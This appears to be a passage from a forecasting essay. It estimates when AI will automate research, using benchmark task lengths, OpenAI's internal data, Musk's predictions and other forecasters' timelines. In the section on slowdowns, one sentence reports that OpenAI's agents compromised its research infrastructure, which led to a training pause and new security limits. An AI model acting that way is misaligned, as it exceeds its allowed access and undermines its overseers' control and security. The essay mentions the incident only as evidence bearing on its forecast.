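Naam thinks that forecasters who extrapolate benchmarks are badly wrong about real work, and his main evidence is OpenAI's data. He looks at the length of task at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the benchmark estimate, he starts with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. He then converts the index into task lengths of the kind METR measures, which gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September.

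That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for the work its researchers actually delegate and 177 times Google's figure. These ratios imply real task lengths of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when calculated from the benchmark scores of the models each company had measured. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

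The best reply begins with the 80 percent threshold, which impossible tasks can distort. Suppose a quarter of what researchers ask for is impossible, because the data are broken or the idea is bad. An agent that never made a mistake would then succeed 75 percent of the time at every length, and would have no 80 percent task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he answers, and outsiders can't tell how common they are. But the data look as if something like this is happening. On METR's benchmark in the spring, the best models managed about 12 hours at 50 percent success and 3 hours at 80 percent, a fourfold difference. Inside OpenAI, the lengths are roughly 3 hours at 50 percent and 12 minutes at 80 percent, a fifteenfold difference. When success falls that slowly as tasks get longer, many of the failures probably have little to do with length.

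The other half of the reply is about growth. A gap of 133 times is about seven doublings. The task lengths on METR's chart have been doubling every four months, so if performance on real work improved at the same speed, it would reach the benchmark's present level in about 28 months. With the matched ratio of 33, the delay is 20 months. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

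ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a compatible result in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by varying METR's assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that size is far too small to explain a factor of 133, so Naam is right that the benchmark lengths don't describe everyday research. They are better evidence about the speed of progress.

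A delay of 20 to 28 months still matters a lot for a claim due in 16 months. Anyone who reads a date directly from the benchmark should add about two years. The extrapolation from OpenAI's internal figures doesn't need this correction because it starts from the lower numbers.

### The forecast for March 2028

The forecaster now has to estimate how strongly this evidence favours success by the deadline. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds.

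| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 3 (25%) | Two counts, averaged |
| Fast internal gains and faster progress at Anthropic | × 3 | Judgement |
| Weak research judgement and inference coding | × 0.75 | Judgement |
| Odds after the evidence | 0.75 to 1 (43%) | Arithmetic |
| Chance that no deliberate slowdown pushes success past the deadline | 90% | Judgement |
| Probability by 31 March 2028 | 39% | Arithmetic |

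The 90 percent allows for the real possibility of a pause long enough to affect the forecast, such as a year. A pause of a few weeks would hardly matter. After OpenAI found in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. New security limits in August cut the computing power for its Astra models by a further 59 percent in a week, although other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

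Applying the same evidence to the later dates, with a smaller allowance for a slowdown, gives about 65 percent by December 2029 and 85 percent by January 2033. The probability reaches 50 percent around the end of 2028.

| Change to one input | Probability by March 2028 |
|---|---|
| Start from Musk's products alone (12.5%) | 22% |
| Start from leaders' AI claims alone (43%) | 57% |
| Evidence of fast gains counts × 1.5 | 25% |
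| Evidence of fast gains counts × 6 | 54% |
| 75% chance of no serious slowdown | 32% |

The answer depends most on the choice of reference class, and almost as much on the weight given to the internal data. Altman's fame as a founder counts only through any effect it has already had on OpenAI's funding and staff.

The wording matters about as much as any of these. OpenAI has perhaps a 60 percent chance of simply announcing by March 2028 that it has met the goal, given how it judged its own progress on the intern goal.

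### Musk's superhuman AI by the end of 2027

On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would outdo people at every digital task, excluding only work that involves "shaping atoms". Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* took the prediction to cover coding, research, writing, legal work and design.

Since his April 2024 forecast of AI smarter than any one human, Musk's date has moved 24 months in about 29, so the finish has come only about five months closer. If it kept approaching at that rate, the remaining 16 months would take about eight years, which means 2034. (Two differently worded claims make a very rough line.)

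Musk's date has already shifted again. Mehta reports in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that in September Musk gave the end of 2027 or 2028 for AI outperforming people in all fields. Taking the end of 2028, his date has moved 36 months later in about 29 months. The new claim is broader than the earlier one, though, so a later date is reasonable.

As with self-driving, Musk's predicted date carries almost no information, because he would probably have said something similar whatever the state of AI. In 2024 he based his forecast on the growth of AI hardware, about tenfold a year or faster, but he could make a similar argument every year. A forecaster should set his date aside and estimate how likely the predicted event is without it.

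A single exception would make the literal claim about "anything" false. Marcus mentions two possible exceptions, AI's tendency to make things up and the writing of novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and the literal claim deserves a probability of less than 5 percent. In a fairer test, specialists would choose 100 digital tasks in advance, 20 from each of the five fields the newspaper listed. To pass, the AI would have to produce work that judges prefer to a leading professional's on at least 90 tasks, without knowing who produced which.

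Research is digital, so an AI that passed this test could also do the job of an automated researcher. Musk's claim therefore can't be more probable than some lab having such a researcher by the end of 2027. That deadline is three months earlier than OpenAI's, but any company counts, so 40 percent is a reasonable estimate. The forecaster then has to guess how likely AI is to also be superhuman at law, design and the rest by the same date.

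| By | Some lab has an automated researcher | Superhuman at the rest too, if so | Musk's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| End of 2029 | 70% | 55% | 39% |
| January 2033 | 90% | 80% | 72% |

All of the numbers in the two middle columns are judgements. There are two rough checks on them. Musk met one in eight of his ambitious dates, which is close to 10 percent. His slip factor of 3.2, applied to the 16 months he allowed, gives late 2030, and the table passes 50 percent at about that time. (The agreement is partly luck.)

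The chance that AI is also superhuman at everything else matters most. If an automated researcher quickly improved AI at other tasks, that chance might be 75 percent rather than 25, which would raise the overall chance by the end of 2027 from 10 percent to 30. Halving the chance of an automated researcher would lower the overall chance only to 5 percent.

### How other forecasters compare

Some outside forecasters now agree with Musk more than with the table. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow things down. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, a much higher bar than OpenAI's. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028,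 which is close to both Musk's claim and his deadline.

Others are far more conservative.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power, early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 |
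| The same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The last three rows come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review by the research organisation RAND. The survey looks least useful here because its answers date from 2023, its median for the first milestone had moved 13 years closer in one year, and both of its milestones include physical work, which Musk excluded. Reframing a question can also shift the answers by ten to 15 years. The 69-year gap between two milestones that sound almost the same suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

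Sarma and colleagues found that estimates had moved earlier under every method they reviewed. They also point out that too few forecasts have resolved to show which method is well calibrated. People with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often still disagree.

Lifland and colleagues deserve more attention because their near-term forecasts have been fairly accurate. But they changed their minds mainly because of the METR assessment, whose best evidence is secret. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given progress as fast as they now infer less than a 4 percent chance. They admit they don't yet know why the model was wrong, so it is risky to rely on a corrected version of it for a 2027 date. Most of their methods also extrapolate from the same few months of fast progress.

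Their dates have also moved, but earlier, while Musk's moved later. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), was slightly earlier again. They also conceded that nobody knows what task length on METR's chart would correspond to such a system, or whether any length would.

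Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026, Cotra expected that by the end of the year the best models would succeed at 24-hour software tasks half the time. Within weeks, METR estimated that one model could already do this for tasks of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The interval around METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it's hard to say how wrong the forecast was. Still, forecasters who keep revising in one direction have probably been revising too little each time, which is part of the reason for tripling the odds on OpenAI's goal.

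OpenAI's next set of figures will be a better guide than any of these. If the trend since March continues, its agents should complete about 62 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks by April 2027. If half of the past gain came from better delegation and that source no longer produces gains, the figure will be nearer 48 percent. A result near 62 percent should raise the 39 percent probability for March 2028 above 50 percent, and a result near 48 percent should lower it to about 25 percent.
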